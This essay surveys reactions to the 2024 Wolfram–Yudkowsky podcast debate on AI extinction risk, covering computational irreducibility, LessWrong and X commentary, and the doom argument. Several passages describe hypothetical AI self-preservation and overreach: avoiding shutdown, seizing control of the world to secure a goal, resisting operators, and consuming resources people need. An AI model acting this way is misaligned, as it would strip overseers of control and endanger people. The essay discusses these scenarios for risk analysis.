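# How AI safety commentators received the 2024 Wolfram–Yudkowsky debate

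## The November 2024 conversation and what the two men argued

On 11 November 2024 Tim Scarfe's podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, which covers AI research, cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, released a conversation between Stephen Wolfram and Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether advanced AI will kill everyone. The conversation lasts four hours and nineteen minutes. Yudkowsky argued that AI much smarter than humans, built with current methods, will probably cause human extinction (the "doom argument"). Wolfram granted that there were risks. According to the description of the episode, *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), he doubted that AI systems would necessarily become goal-directed in the way Yudkowsky fears, meaning they would steer the world toward particular outcomes across varied circumstances.

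Wolfram founded and heads the software company Wolfram Research. He created the mathematics program Mathematica and the question-answering system Wolfram|Alpha, and he wrote *A New Kind of Science*, a book about what very simple programs can do. In recent years he has worked mostly on fundamental physics.

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, the forum where much discussion of AI extinction risk takes place, and works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He says in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he has worked since 2001 on how to shape a powerful artificial mind so that it does not kill everyone. MIRI (2025) quotes him as objecting even to the phrase "AI risk", on the grounds that nobody would speak of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were headed straight for Earth.

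### Rule 30 and computational irreducibility

In the conversation, Wolfram drew on computational irreducibility, an idea he has used through most of his career. A process is computationally irreducible when the only way to find out its outcome is to run every step. His standard example is a program called Rule 30.

Rule 30 works on a row of cells, each black or white. To get the next row, look at each cell together with its left and right neighbors. The new cell is black if exactly one of these two statements is true: the left neighbor is black; the cell itself or its right neighbor (or both) is black. Starting from a single black cell, the first rows come out like this, with # for black:

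```
row 0   . . . . . # . . . . .
row 1   . . . . # # # . . . .
row 2   . . . # # . . # . . .
row 3   . . # # . # # # # . .
row 4   . # # . . # . . . # .
row 5   # # . # # # # . # # #
```

Some of the pattern is easy to predict. A line of algebra proves that its two leftmost cells are black in every row after the first. The middle is harder to predict. In *Computation and the Future of the Human Condition*, Wolfram (2010) called Rule 30 the most remarkable thing he had ever discovered, because such a simple rule produces a pattern that mostly looks random. By then, Mathematica had used it to generate random numbers for 23 years.

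The closely related Rule 90 has the kind of shortcut that is missing here. In Rule 90, a new cell is black when exactly one of its two neighbors is black, whatever its own color. Starting with two black cells therefore gives the same result as overlaying the patterns from each one alone and canceling doubled blacks. This additivity leads to a formula. If the positions in row *t* are numbered from −*t* on the left to *t* on the right, the cell at position *x* is black exactly when *t* + *x* is even and the binomial coefficient "*t* choose (*t* + *x*)/2" is odd. Comparing binary digits is enough to tell whether the coefficient is odd, so finding the color of a cell in row one billion takes about thirty comparisons.

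Rule 30 does not add up in this way. Write black as 1, white as 0, and the left, center and right cells as L, C and R. The new cell is black if L + C + R + C×R is odd and white if it is even. The product C×R means that the effect of one black cell depends on its neighbor, so nobody can work out each starting cell's contribution separately and sum them. No known formula avoids this problem. To learn the color of the middle cell in row 1,000, one runs the rule row by row, filling in about a million cells.

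Wolfram's reason for expecting no shortcut is more general than this. His Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that, above a low threshold of complexity, all programs perform computations of equal sophistication. A predictor can get ahead of a system only if its computations are more sophisticated than the system's, as when astronomers calculate where a planet will be without tracing its whole orbit. If the two are equally sophisticated, the predictor can only watch the system run. The principle is not a proof that Rule 30 has no shortcut. Wolfram also said that an irreducible system always contains endless "pockets of reducibility", where some predictions work. The two black cells at the left edge are a small example. This qualification matters for any argument about AI that uses the idea of irreducibility.

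### Yudkowsky's argument

The doom argument begins with how developers make AI systems. They set up a score rather than writing down the system's goals, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until it scores well. The outer objective is what the score rewards, and the inner objective is what the finished system pursues. The procedure never checks the inner objective directly, so any inner objective that leads to good scores during training will pass.

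Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, summarized the gap on the podcast Clearer Thinking as "You don't get what you train for" and illustrated it with human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who survived and passed on their genes. It produced people with a taste for fatty food, which led them to eat well in the ancestral environment. Then people invented Oreos and Doritos. The small difference between what humans pursued and what selection favored became large once technology improved, and Soares expects the helpfulness of today's AI systems to carry over just as badly.

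The next step in Yudkowsky's argument is that a capable system gets what it pursues. He deliberately uses a loose notion of intelligence here. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), he pointed out that humans can build space shuttles and mice cannot, and treated that difference as the thing to explain before offering any theory of it. He said that someone asked to define fire a few centuries ago would have done better to describe the bright hot stuff that comes out of wood than to talk about phlogiston. Harris proposed "the ability to meet goals" as a general description of intelligence. On that description, a system far more intelligent than people prevails when its goals conflict with theirs.

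The goals would conflict because of instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals lead a capable agent to the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. A comment under the LessWrong post *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* gives the harmless-sounding example of an AI asked to make an exact physical copy of a strawberry. The job needs decades of progress in materials science and a lot of equipment that does not yet exist, and a nuclear war in the meantime would ruin the plan. An AI that wants to be nearly certain of success therefore has a reason to take control of the world, if it can do so in a way that puts the plan at less risk than leaving humanity in charge.

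The post's author objected that disabling the nuclear weapons would take less effort. The commenter replied that governments would repair them, build new ones from stockpiled uranium, or mine more. Reliably preventing a nuclear war would take either overwhelming force or the power to persuade every nuclear government to disarm permanently, and either one comes close to ruling the world. The author then added a separate reason, which was that people would not want such an AI to run, so their survival threatens its own.

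This chain requires the system to push very hard for near-certainty, though it doesn't require malice or a programming mistake. The need for such extreme effort is the easiest part of the argument to doubt. Even the post's author, who expects AI to kill everyone if development continues as it is, did not see why almost every goal would make an AI "go hard enough".

### Wolfram's starting position

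Wolfram had written about AI and purpose long before 2024, and that earlier writing contains most of what he pressed Yudkowsky on. In *AI & The Future Of Civilization* (Wolfram, 2016), he says that people supply goals and machines carry them out. He had once assumed that brains do something far beyond what happens in a cloud or a flowing liquid, but his work on computation persuaded him otherwise. He found no bright line between what is intelligent and what is merely computational. His children tease him for saying that the weather has a mind of its own, but he calls the remark "not as silly as it first seems".

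If intelligence is that common, something else must set humans apart, and Wolfram thinks it is their history. Biology, psychology and culture give people their particular purposes. A box on a desk that thinks as well as a brain would lack those purposes, and while carrying out a goal can be automated, there is no obvious way to automate inventing one. This contradicts the first step of the doom argument, in which goals arise as a by-product of training without anybody supplying them.

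He had also long questioned what it means for a thing to have a purpose. In the 2010 talk he asked whether a chipped flint is a Stone Age tool or a stone that happened to get chipped. He said the same behavior can often be described either by its mechanism or by what it achieves. A falling object, for example, follows a mechanism and also minimizes its potential energy. He suggested testing for purpose by checking whether the thing's construction is minimal for achieving the supposed purpose or includes a lot that the purpose doesn't require. After years on that problem, he would question the word "wants" in a sentence like "the AI wants to survive".

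The two men were closer on one point than their conclusions suggest. Wolfram predicted in 2010 that more and more technology would come from searching through possible programs instead of building them step by step, and that people would know such programs worked without readily understanding how. This fairly describes the neural networks that worry Yudkowsky, though Wolfram presented it then as good news for invention.

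### The four hours

The central dispute arrived late in the episode, according to the timestamped topic list that Machine Learning Street Talk published with it. The discussion turned to computational irreducibility and the limits of intelligence at 6:46. If a process is irreducible, even a smarter machine cannot skip to its outcome, though people later disputed how reassuring that is. A topic called "Existential Risk and Species Succession" began at 20:09 and lasted a little over three minutes before the discussion moved to consciousness.

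The LessWrong post *Theories With Mentalistic Atoms Are As Validly Called Theories...* quotes several exchanges from this first hour, using an AI-generated transcript. In one, Wolfram rejected the idea of a "single index of smart". He said he had never believed in *g*, the psychologists' measure of general intelligence, and that he was good at some things and knew he was dumb at others. He was also untroubled by the thought of being outclassed. According to the blog post *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), he remarked at various points that he had long been used to facing computers smarter than he is, and that he regards the universe as smarter too.

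Wolfram and Yudkowsky also discussed which things can be conscious. When Wolfram raised the view that only something with exactly the design of a human brain qualifies, Yudkowsky said he did not hold it. "So where's the boundary?" Wolfram asked. Later he asked how Yudkowsky would feel about a person whose thread of consciousness moved gradually into an AI until the brain failed and only the AI was left. He wanted to know whether that outcome would preserve or destroy what makes life fun.

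The most consequential exchange was about value. Yudkowsky said that the universe "gets a little darker" whenever somebody is shot in the head or dies of old age, even though the atoms carry on as before. Wolfram replied that he agreed "viscerally" but had a hard time with it "scientifically". It struck him as a "spiritual" kind of statement, which he said was not necessarily bad. Ethics, he said, "is not a scientific field", and he could see no abstract way to settle what ought to happen. He could imagine that even some humans would put the planet ahead of humanity. Listeners would disagree about whether this amounted to dismissing human survival, though Wolfram had said only that science could not support a feeling he shared.

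From 54:39 the two men discussed persuasion, mathematical truth, ethics again, and quantum mechanics, and at 1:21:21 they reached the question of how an AI would perceive physical law. Wolfram already had a theory about this. *Observer Theory* claims to derive the core laws of twentieth-century physics from two features of human observers, their limited computing power and their belief that they persist through time. A different observer might then find different laws. According to *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, he argued that merely thinking a million times faster could break the human concept of space, and that an AI might have a physics both alien and valid, though to us it would still appear to be following our physics. According to the same post, Yudkowsky said, roughly, that the universe runs on quarks whatever anyone thinks the laws are, and Wolfram answered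 that quarks have different masses at different energy scales.

At about 1:38, the conversation turned to machine learning and the difference between a system that predicts and one that acts. Ten minutes later, the two men took up Wolfram's old question of whether to describe an AI by its mechanism or by its purposes, which they discussed for over twenty minutes. Wolfram began by asking what "wanting" is and whether the word treats machines as people. He also proposed his own account of how things go wrong, in which small accidental quirks of a machine-learning system could lead to unwanted behavior later. This is close to the gap Yudkowsky describes between outer and inner objectives, but Wolfram explained it through mechanism, without any talk of wanting.

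Goals and extinction, the core of the disagreement, took up about a third of the recording, filling most of the time from 2:50:30 on. Inner objectives did not become a separate topic until 3:19:44. According to the LessWrong post, Wolfram was by then willing to suppose that an AI would probably end up with at least one subgoal nobody intended. He then asked whether a goal picked arbitrarily from all possible goals is, on average, lethal. His intuition was that it is not, and he compared the possible goals to the set of all possible mollusk shells, each of which turns out to fit some story in its environment. Yudkowsky's reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that nearly all goals, however different, require the same resources.

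Toward the end, Yudkowsky seems to have grown impatient with definitions. One commenter on the post remembers him saying, roughly, that he was reporting a forest fire and Wolfram was answering that they first had to define fire. If the memory is right, Yudkowsky had used the same image with Harris six years earlier.

Wolfram did not concede. According to the LessWrong post, he advised Yudkowsky to firm up his rough calculations because the two men did not share the intuitions that would make the conclusion obvious. MIRI reported in its February 2025 newsletter that he was not yet convinced that AI development would cause extinction but considered himself convincible. A LessWrong commenter likewise recalled him admitting that he "could be convinced" and saying that he now understood Yudkowsky's point better. One other commenter is the only source for his remark that he could not do much processing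 of the arguments "in real time".

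## First reactions on social media, in newsletters and on podcasts

Wolfram ended the conversation saying he could still be convinced, but listeners made up their minds sooner. The blog post *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* appeared on 12 November 2024, the day after the episode, and was mildly favorable. Its author had expected the two men mostly to talk past each other, and wrote that they sometimes did, but that whenever this started "they worked hard at understanding what each was getting at". By the fourth hour, in the discussion of goals and extinction that begins at 2:50:30, they had come to understand each other.

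The author still had a hard time recommending the whole debate. They found much of the earlier talk tangential and thought the material on computation and AI risk would fit into "a tight 2K words or so". The debate ran for four hours and nineteen minutes, which is nearly 40,000 words at an ordinary speaking pace.

Most of the other early reactions are posts on X that Zvi Mowshowitz collected in his long weekly survey of AI news, published on Substack and LessWrong. Issue 90, from that same week, has a short item on the debate made up largely of these posts. Mowshowitz wrote that it was "by all accounts" a "good faith real debate", but that he had not listened to it, on the advice of Twitter.

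Mowshowitz was willing to cover long podcasts. In the same issue, he discussed at greater length Lex Fridman's five-hour interview with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, which came out on the same day as the debate. The interview may have drawn attention away from the debate.

### Tenobrus's running commentary

The X user Tenobrus posted while listening to the debate, and Mowshowitz quoted several of the posts. Their common theme is that Wolfram seemed to be hearing for the first time arguments that people who follow AI risk have known for years.

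By Tenobrus's account, Wolfram said at one point that if you let computation do what it does, most of the results will be things humans do not care about, just as in nature. Tenobrus commented that Yudkowsky "was explaining paperclip maximizers to him. LMAO." The paperclip maximizer is a standard thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. The joke is that Wolfram had reached the premise of the thought experiment in his own terms, which is that people value very few of the things a powerful process might produce.

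Mowshowitz extends the joke in his item. He writes that people always ask for one exact extinction scenario, yet Wolfram sounded as though he already knew how to answer them. A forecaster does not need to know which outcome will happen if nearly every outcome is one that humans would not choose.

That argument skips a step. Many natural processes produce nothing people care about, and most of them don't kill people. The conclusion that an unwanted outcome would be fatal also depends on the system being powerful and seeking the resources people live on. Wolfram doubted this step later in the recording, when he compared arbitrary goals to the set of all possible mollusk shells.

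Wolfram asked for the exact scenario. Tenobrus reported that Yudkowsky answered with "GPT-7 or 14, who knows when exactly", meaning some future OpenAI model, and then made "the classic inner versus outer optimizer argument". A language model's outer objective is what it is trained to do, which is to accurately predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The inner objective it learns could differ, and could give it reasons to gather resources or avoid shutdown even if predicting text would not.

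Wolfram said he had recently looked more closely at machine learning and found that the results tend to meet their objective in surprising and incomprehensible ways. "Again, surprisingly, this is new to him," Tenobrus wrote in another post.

This criticism is only partly fair. Wolfram had predicted as early as 2010 that there would be programs that work in ways people can't readily understand, so the general idea was not new to him, though he had recently examined one important case of it. Tenobrus had more reason to be surprised at how little Wolfram seemed to know of what others had written about the danger. On LessWrong, people argued over whether Wolfram should have prepared, and one commenter answered Tenobrus by saying that Wolfram was wearing a "scientific hat".

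Accounts of Wolfram's manner differed. Machine Learning Street Talk, which was promoting its episode, credited him with a "signature measured perspective". Mowshowitz gathered from Tenobrus's posts that Wolfram had been "world-class levels of pedantic", but granted that his curiosity seemed real and that the answers mattered to how Wolfram thinks.

### Did Wolfram say that human extinction would be good?

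In the most damaging of the posts, Tenobrus wrote that Wolfram had finished one stage of the discussion "by literally saying that caring about humanity seems almost spiritual and unscientific". Mowshowitz, relying only on the posts, went further. He wrote that it sounded as if Wolfram had declared other people's preferences invalid and held that "human extinction is good because what matters is computation", though he ended the sentence with a question mark.

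A reader who had listened to the debate replied "No, he didn't" in the Substack comments. This reader had read all of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, and followed most of the live streams from Wolfram's physics project. By this reader's account, when Yudkowsky called it bad for an artificial species to replace humanity, Wolfram asked whether he meant bad from the human point of view or in some more objective sense. Yudkowsky said he meant the human point of view. Wolfram did then say something close to the "spiritual" remark, but he added that as a human he too would much prefer humanity to make it.

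Someone who had not listened to the debate asked whether Wolfram had just refused to accept that extinction was bad, without proposing any other value. The reply quoted him at length. After agreeing "viscerally" and making the remark about a spiritual statement, Wolfram says it would be nice if humans could carry on with what they like doing "without all being killed by AIs". In another passage, he says the right outcome is a question of how humans feel about it, and that he feels "preserving the kind of things human do is a good thing".

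Judging by these words, the reader is right and Mowshowitz's summary is wrong. Wolfram treated human preferences as the only thing that could settle the question, which is close to the opposite of calling them invalid. He said his own preference was for survival. His remark about letting computation do what it does described what tends to happen, and he drew no conclusion from it about what ought to happen.

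Tenobrus's post is more accurate, because "spiritual" and "scientifically" are both Wolfram's words, but it changes what he applied them to. Yudkowsky had said that the universe gets a little darker when somebody dies. Wolfram objected to this as a scientific claim about the universe, but said that he too cared whether people live.

"The kind of things human do" could in principle continue after humans are gone. An AI successor that composed music and argued about physics might still be doing them, and in the same hour Wolfram had asked about a person whose consciousness moves gradually into a machine. Still, the passage about not being killed by AIs is hard to reconcile with indifference to whether people themselves survive.

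Even so, the exchange was not a good use of the time. The doom argument is a prediction that people will die, and whether their deaths would be objectively bad has no bearing on that prediction. Both men preferred that it not come true. They could have moved on once Yudkowsky had said that he meant bad for humans.

The reader who defended Wolfram shared this impatience. He or she complained of unproductive philosophical side debates, such as whether anyone can define technology well enough to call one technology better than another. The reader thought the moderator should have stepped in several times, but that both guests had made clear at his first attempt that he was out of his depth. As a result, they rushed through what the reader considered the real disagreement in the last minutes: whether the odd subgoals that training produces need to be goal-directed at all.

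Mowshowitz's line about extinction stayed in the newsletter. The reader's correction was in the Substack comments, which are separate from those on the LessWrong copy, so people who read the item on LessWrong could easily have missed it.

### frc's reply and Yudkowsky's verdict

Mowshowitz also quoted a reply by an X user called frc, who thought the debate had settled the matter. Yudkowsky "is obviously right, has always been obviously right", frc wrote, and everyone else is "just coping" because they do not want him to be right. In frc's view, Wolfram was "grasping for any philosophical dead end to hide in" to avoid that conclusion, though he was far too intelligent to believe his own excuses. As examples, frc mocked Wolfram's questions about whether behavior can really show that an AI has goals and what it means to want something.

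Mowshowitz noted that he had found this reply only because Yudkowsky reposted it, so the reply is poor evidence of how X users in general reacted.

This account of Wolfram's motives is also doubtful. In 2010 he was already asking how anyone can tell whether a thing has a purpose, using chipped flints and falling objects as examples, in a discussion that was not about human extinction. He may also have found the question convenient in 2024, but a listener cannot tell that from the fact that he asked it.

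Yudkowsky's own assessment was milder than the reply he reposted. He wrote that he wished for a long recorded talk with a prominent scientist who already accepted that it is "a Big Deal" whether everyone on Earth, including children, is about to die, and who would press him to explain why credible people such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, seem to believe it. He acknowledged that this would be hard to read as anything but criticism of Wolfram, but said he did not mean it that way. Wolfram had asked the questions that interested him, and Yudkowsky wanted another version of the conversation, with a scientist who asked equally sharp questions but had "different priorities".

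To avoid being misunderstood, he added that the debate had been "a fine conversation" and that he was glad it had happened. It had let him explain points that do not usually come up, such as "the exact epistemic meaning of saying that X is trying for goal Y", that is, what someone who says this claims to know about X. He also wanted to answer the further questions he thought some people had.

He singled out almost the same point that frc had ridiculed. Mowshowitz had also mocked it, listing "does water want to fall down" among Wolfram's "very detailed technical questions".

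The question about water matters to the doom argument. Water runs downhill and stops behind a dam, but a thirsty animal that comes to a fence looks for a way around it. An observer who says the animal is trying to reach the river is predicting that it will keep finding new routes as the obstacles change. The observer can predict this without knowing which route it will take or what, if anything, it feels. The doom argument depends on advanced AI being like the animal in this one respect, so that blocking one dangerous plan leads the system to look for another. A well-placed barrier may be enough if the system is more like water.

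The argument depends on what "trying" means, and Yudkowsky evidently thought Wolfram's question about it worth answering. But he regretted how many hours he had spent on what interested Wolfram, and would have liked an interviewer who began with the possibility that everyone dies.

### Claims of victory and MIRI's notice

Some accelerationists apparently thought that Yudkowsky had lost badly. The evidence is a single LessWrong comment, whose author reported reading Twitter reactions from "e/acc people" along the lines of "Eliezer got destroyed lol". E/acc, or effective accelerationism, is a movement that wants AI development to go faster. The commenter was convinced that these people "clearly hadn't watched a second of the discussion", but named none of them and linked to none of their posts, and the originals have not surfaced. At least a few such posts probably existed, but it is unclear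 how many there were or whether any of them contained an argument.

The commenter replied that Wolfram had "literally partially conceded" by saying at the end that he could be convinced. This claims too much in the other direction, because someone who says he could be convinced has not yet been convinced. Wolfram had granted from the start that there were risks, and at the end he still did not accept that extinction was the likely result.

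No substantial podcast response to the debate has come to light, including on Doom Debates, a show devoted to arguments about AI and extinction.

MIRI (2025) published a notice of the conversation on 6 February, nearly three months after the episode. The notice was three sentences long and came first among nine updates in the institute's newsletter. MIRI called the episode "a long conversation with many interesting detours" and acknowledged that Wolfram remained unconvinced. Yudkowsky works at MIRI and had been defending its message, so the institute had good reason to announce a win if it thought he had one, but it did not. It also did not complain about Wolfram's questions, unless it meant "detours" as a complaint.

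## The LessWrong discussion of Wolfram's definitional questions

Most of the argument on LessWrong was about Wolfram's habit of asking what a word means before discussing the claim that uses it. The fullest account comes from Tahp, a pseudonymous writer who shares Wolfram's interest in fundamental physics. The strawberry argument took place in Tahp's post.

The first hour left Tahp "incredibly frustrated" because, in Tahp's view, Wolfram kept raising points as if nobody had thought of them, when Yudkowsky had written ten thousand words on each in 2008. Tahp thought the questions became relevant somewhere in the second hour. Tahp considered Wolfram's worry about small accidental quirks in machine learning a real issue, and found it "kind of a joy" to hear two smart people trying to understand each other.

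Wolfram reached the point by talking about systems that steer toward outcomes, and about which regions in the space of possible goals are dangerous when something powerful pursues them, rather than asking what "wanting" is. This let him discuss Yudkowsky's claim without first accepting the word "want". Tahp could not see how Wolfram had reached the point at all, but conceded that "maybe the rabbit holes were necessary to get there".

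In *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk*, Bill Benzon wrote that the two men came to understand each other's answers later, in the fourth hour. This is compatible with Tahp's account, which described when Wolfram started asking useful questions.

### Tahp's answer to "what is bad?"

Tahp noticed a pattern in the debate's detours, in which Yudkowsky would say that AI will do bad things and Wolfram would ask what "bad" really is. Tahp proposed dropping the attempt at neutrality and taking the human point of view. People don't want to die, so the question is whether they will. Answering it doesn't require a theory of value or a full account of the AI's experiences and its code's goals. Tahp suggested drawing a circle around anything that steers the world toward particular configurations and asking whether people would like those configurations.

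Tahp responded to Wolfram's point about alien physics in the same way. He agreed that an AI might not share the human concept of space. But Wolfram had granted that the AI would still look to us as though it were following our physics, so it seemed obvious to Tahp that we should do the whole calculation in our own reference frame. A passenger on a train and a person on the platform disagree about how fast a dropped glass is moving, but both can work out that it will hit the floor. Similarly, people would still either live or die even if an AI had no concept that matched "person" or "death".

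Alien concepts could make the calculation harder, though, because it is difficult to predict what a system will steer toward if its goals are framed in terms nobody else has. Another commenter under Tahp's post listed "ontology shifts", or changes in what a mind takes the world to be made of, among the unsolved problems of building a safe AI. The same list included translating between human concepts and the AI's own in a way that keeps working in new situations. A developer who trains an AI to protect people needs the AI's concept of a person to stay close to the human one as it learns more, so there is more reason to worry if Wolfram was right about alien physics.

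Tahp had the impression that Yudkowsky could not get Wolfram to say that everyone dying is bad and that they should work out whether it will happen. In the passages that a reader quoted on Substack, Wolfram did say that everyone dying is bad, but he was slow to move on to whether it will happen.

### The forest fire

Commenters under the post were harder on Wolfram than Tahp was. The one who remembered Yudkowsky's forest fire remark called Wolfram "deliberately obtuse", a naive genius who would not play along, and said that smart teenagers talk like that. This commenter accepted that the discussion needed some definitions, including what "agency" means, what it means for technology to want something, and even what "human" will mean in 2070, but complained that Wolfram went too far and kept returning to his own favorite ideas.

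Yudkowsky is forecasting a catastrophe, and the debate was about whether his forecast is right. The fire comparison is persuasive because nobody standing beside a burning forest needs a definition of fire, but a closer comparison would be a ranger who says that a forest is dry enough to burn down this summer. It would be sensible to ask the ranger how dry is dry enough, and one could check the answer against forests that burned and forests that didn't.

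Yudkowsky's earlier use of the fire example avoids this problem. In the 2018 conversation that MIRI published, he was talking about intelligence, and people can already observe that humans are more competent than chimpanzees, chimpanzees than mice, and mice than spiders. The advice to point to examples first and define the term later is good when such observable examples exist.

Two commenters also found fault with Yudkowsky. The one who brought up the fire blamed Wolfram "primarily" but held Yudkowsky "somewhat responsible". This commenter wrote that Yudkowsky explains his ideas vividly but doesn't persuade people who have not already spent time with them, and that he stays too long on a detail or a contrived example when he should be checking that the other person shares his starting assumptions. The second commenter said that a conversation like this depends on one skill, predicting how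 the listener will take your words and adjusting them. This commenter thought neither man did it well, though Yudkowsky did it better.

This view has some merit. Yudkowsky was glad afterward to have explained what it means for a system to try for a goal, so he evidently had an answer to Wolfram's question about wanting. In Machine Learning Street Talk's published topic list, AI motivation first appears at 1:34:59. If Yudkowsky had given his plain explanation of "wants" at the start, the two might have reached the disputed part of his argument sooner.

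### Whether Wolfram should have prepared

Three commenters under Tahp's post remarked that the arguments seemed new to Wolfram. One wrote that Wolfram had not "done the reading" and so gave Yudkowsky no real opposition, and asked whether there were any debates with better-prepared optimists. Someone else asked GPT-4o and shared three suggestions, none of which they had watched. Tahp thought one was familiar and concluded that it might be time to just read old MIRI papers.

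The best defense of Wolfram came from a LessWrong commenter on issue 90 of Mowshowitz's newsletter, who had watched the whole recording and disagreed with Tenobrus's mocking commentary. The commenter wrote that Wolfram was knowingly wearing a "scientific hat", which comes with a ritual of learning new things by picking at the details of everything. According to the commenter, Wolfram often felt like agreeing with a claim but thought he had a duty as a scientist to take it apart first. On this reading, his questions were a way of learning and not a sign of what he believed.

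A second commenter could "totally believe this" but thought that a scientist about to spend four hours in public with an expert should at least skim the titles and abstracts of the expert's main writings, or ask Claude for a summary. The commenter believed Wolfram was smart enough that he would have worked out many of the answers that way. The commenter, whose job involves interviewing researchers, founders and officials, added that even fifteen minutes of looking someone up beforehand prevents a lot of wasted time.

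The defender saw this as bureaucracy, arguing that fewer of these conversations would happen if people expected a guest to have read the other side's work, and that nobody can say how much reading is enough. The two agreed that preparation makes a conversation more efficient but disagreed about whether the better discussions would make up for the ones that never took place.

The defender then argued that a public discussion is also for the people watching, many of whom may learn more from seeing Wolfram think something through for the first time than from joining a dispute between two informed people halfway through. The second commenter called this a good point but said they don't absorb information that way themselves.

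A commenter under Tahp's post had made a similar observation from experience. The commenter agreed that Wolfram had not done the reading and thought he spent most of his time on irrelevant detours, but found that watching his face as he met the arguments made it easier to predict where he would end up. In the commenter's view, people reciting "cached thoughts", or opinions they formed long ago, reveal much less.

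Tahp had also wished that Yudkowsky would talk to someone who had read the Sequences, but doubted it would help. Yudkowsky had debated the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who knew this literature thoroughly, some years earlier, and Tahp found that debate more frustrating in some ways than the one with Wolfram. Ngo had seemed to think that an AI trained only to make predictions would be safe because people would decide what to do with the predictions. Tahp compared this to trying to stop someone from causing harm by carrying out their instructions yourself.

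As that example suggests, Wolfram would probably have learned from a little reading that Yudkowsky meant bad for humans, and what a paperclip maximizer is. He could easily have met the second commenter's modest request to prepare, and doing so would have saved perhaps the first hour. It would not have settled the main dispute, over whether trained systems become goal-directed, because well-read people disagree about that too.

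### The post on "mentalistic atoms"

The LessWrong post *Theories With Mentalistic Atoms Are As Validly Called Theories* traces Wolfram's questions to an assumption that a theory can describe how the world works only if all its basic terms, or "atoms", are non-mentalistic. Mass and position are non-mentalistic atoms, while "smarter", "conscious" and "valuable" are mentalistic ones. The author, who was only about an hour into the recording when the post went up, considers this assumption false and thinks it keeps Wolfram from accepting the doom argument.

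The author begins with intelligence. Wolfram accepts that Alice can beat Bob at chess, and anyone can invent a scale that ranks them. So the author reasons that when Wolfram rejects a "single index of smart", he must be denying that any such scale could be objective in the way that a ranking by kinetic energy is.

The author infers from subtler evidence on consciousness that Wolfram trusts conclusions about a mind only while it stays in the same physical body. Wolfram was surprised that cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them, hasn't worked yet, and he talked about it as a problem of cooling water without letting it expand. But when he discussed moving a mind into a computer, he asked how Yudkowsky would feel.

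On value, Wolfram said that one could make ethics scientific by scanning a person's brain and noting which lobe lights up, but that this would not be useful. The author thinks that because ethics has only thought experiments, Wolfram doubts they can establish anything.

The author disputes the supposed premise, arguing that people constantly reason with mental terms and get reliable results. To predict what others will do, you imagine yourself in their position with a few things changed, and ask "What would I do?" Someone who does this badly gets exploited or disliked, so the answers are tested in practice. People also share a sense that "knowledge is power" is true and that "power is knowledge" is absurd, so the results are not merely private.

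The author concedes that people can't predict a superintelligence by modeling it as a modified copy of themselves, because it would be too unlike a person. At most, they could predict that it would observe the same physical world and seek things useful for almost any goal. But this is the only prediction about a superintelligence that the doom argument depends on, and it doesn't come from imagining oneself in the AI's place.

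The diagnosis fits Wolfram's remarks on value better than his remarks on intelligence. Someone can use mental words freely and still doubt that intelligence is one quantity, just as a sports fan can doubt that sprinters and weightlifters belong on a single scale of athletic ability. Wolfram's 2010 remarks on mechanism and purpose also don't sound like those of someone who bans purposes. The author had not yet reached the debate's own long discussion of that subject, which came much later.

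Another LessWrong commenter, who had spent at least ten hours studying Wolfram's way of thinking, suggested more simply that physicists like Wolfram get caught up in their own ontology. In this view, Wolfram thinks in terms of models that are each good at understanding particular things, which makes general intelligence a strange idea. The commenter also thought Wolfram hardly engaged with the human perspective or with questions about what ought to happen in the first two hours of the debate. This explanation accounts for the same evidence without assuming that Wolfram has a rule about what counts as a theory.

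### The reply from public policy

The first person to reply to the post asked why any of this matters for AI safety, which they considered a matter of public policy. In their account, policymakers get a set of preferences from votes or surveys, then use their best understanding of cause and effect to satisfy them. The preferences don't have to be objective, because policymakers take them as given. "You don't have to solve ethics to set policy," the replier wrote. The replier also argued that no one needs a general theory of intelligence, since an AI needs only some dangerous capabilities to be a threat, and that Wolfram's questions don't need answers in his own terms, because one can challenge his framing.

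This is close to Tahp's remedy, but with voters in place of "our point of view". The post's author answered that there is an objective fact about what people prefer, even if the preferences themselves are not objective. The replier could accept that. The author also said the point was never that objective ethical truth needs to exist, only that it does, which gives up the claim that the AI debate depends on it.

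The author's better answer on capabilities was to invoke instrumental convergence. In the author's example, the oceans could absorb about 3 × 10²⁷ joules of waste heat, roughly the energy needed to boil them away. A superintelligence with randomly chosen goals would have a reason to use them as a coolant and no reason to move the humans first.

The replier's case is incomplete here because a list of dangerous capabilities describes what a system could do, and a policymaker also needs to know what it will do. The claim "If operators try to shut this system down, it will look for a way to stop them" is about cause and effect, and it describes the system as having a goal. Policymakers therefore need some way of telling whether a machine pursues goals, though they don't need a theory of value or consciousness.

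A third participant doubted that government policy would be enough, because in a few years a single lawbreaker with a personal computer might be able to build a dangerous AI. The participant thought the outcome would then depend on whether the AI was coherent, conscious, able to copy itself, and driven to survive and gather resources. But an AI with all the other traits would be equally dangerous whether or not it was conscious.

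### Which questions the doom argument depends on

Yudkowsky's essay *Taboo Your Words* offers a good test for sorting Wolfram's questions. In it, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. Yudkowsky advises banning the word "sound" and having each man say what he means. They turn out not to disagree about what happens in the forest, because Albert means vibrations in the air and Barry means somebody's experience of hearing.

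A related essay, *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, explains why such arguments are hard to drop. People can know Pluto's position, path, shape and mass and still feel that whether it is a planet remains an open question. The test for the debate is to replace the disputed word with a plain description and see whether Wolfram and Yudkowsky would still predict different outcomes.

| Wolfram's question | Plain replacement | Does the forecast of extinction depend on it? |
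|---|---|---|
| What is bad? | People die who would rather live | No. Both men preferred survival. |
| What can be conscious? | There is something it is like to be the AI | No. It affects how bad the loss would be. |
| What is truth? | The AI's beliefs let it predict and act successfully | Hardly. Its concepts may be alien if its plans still work. |
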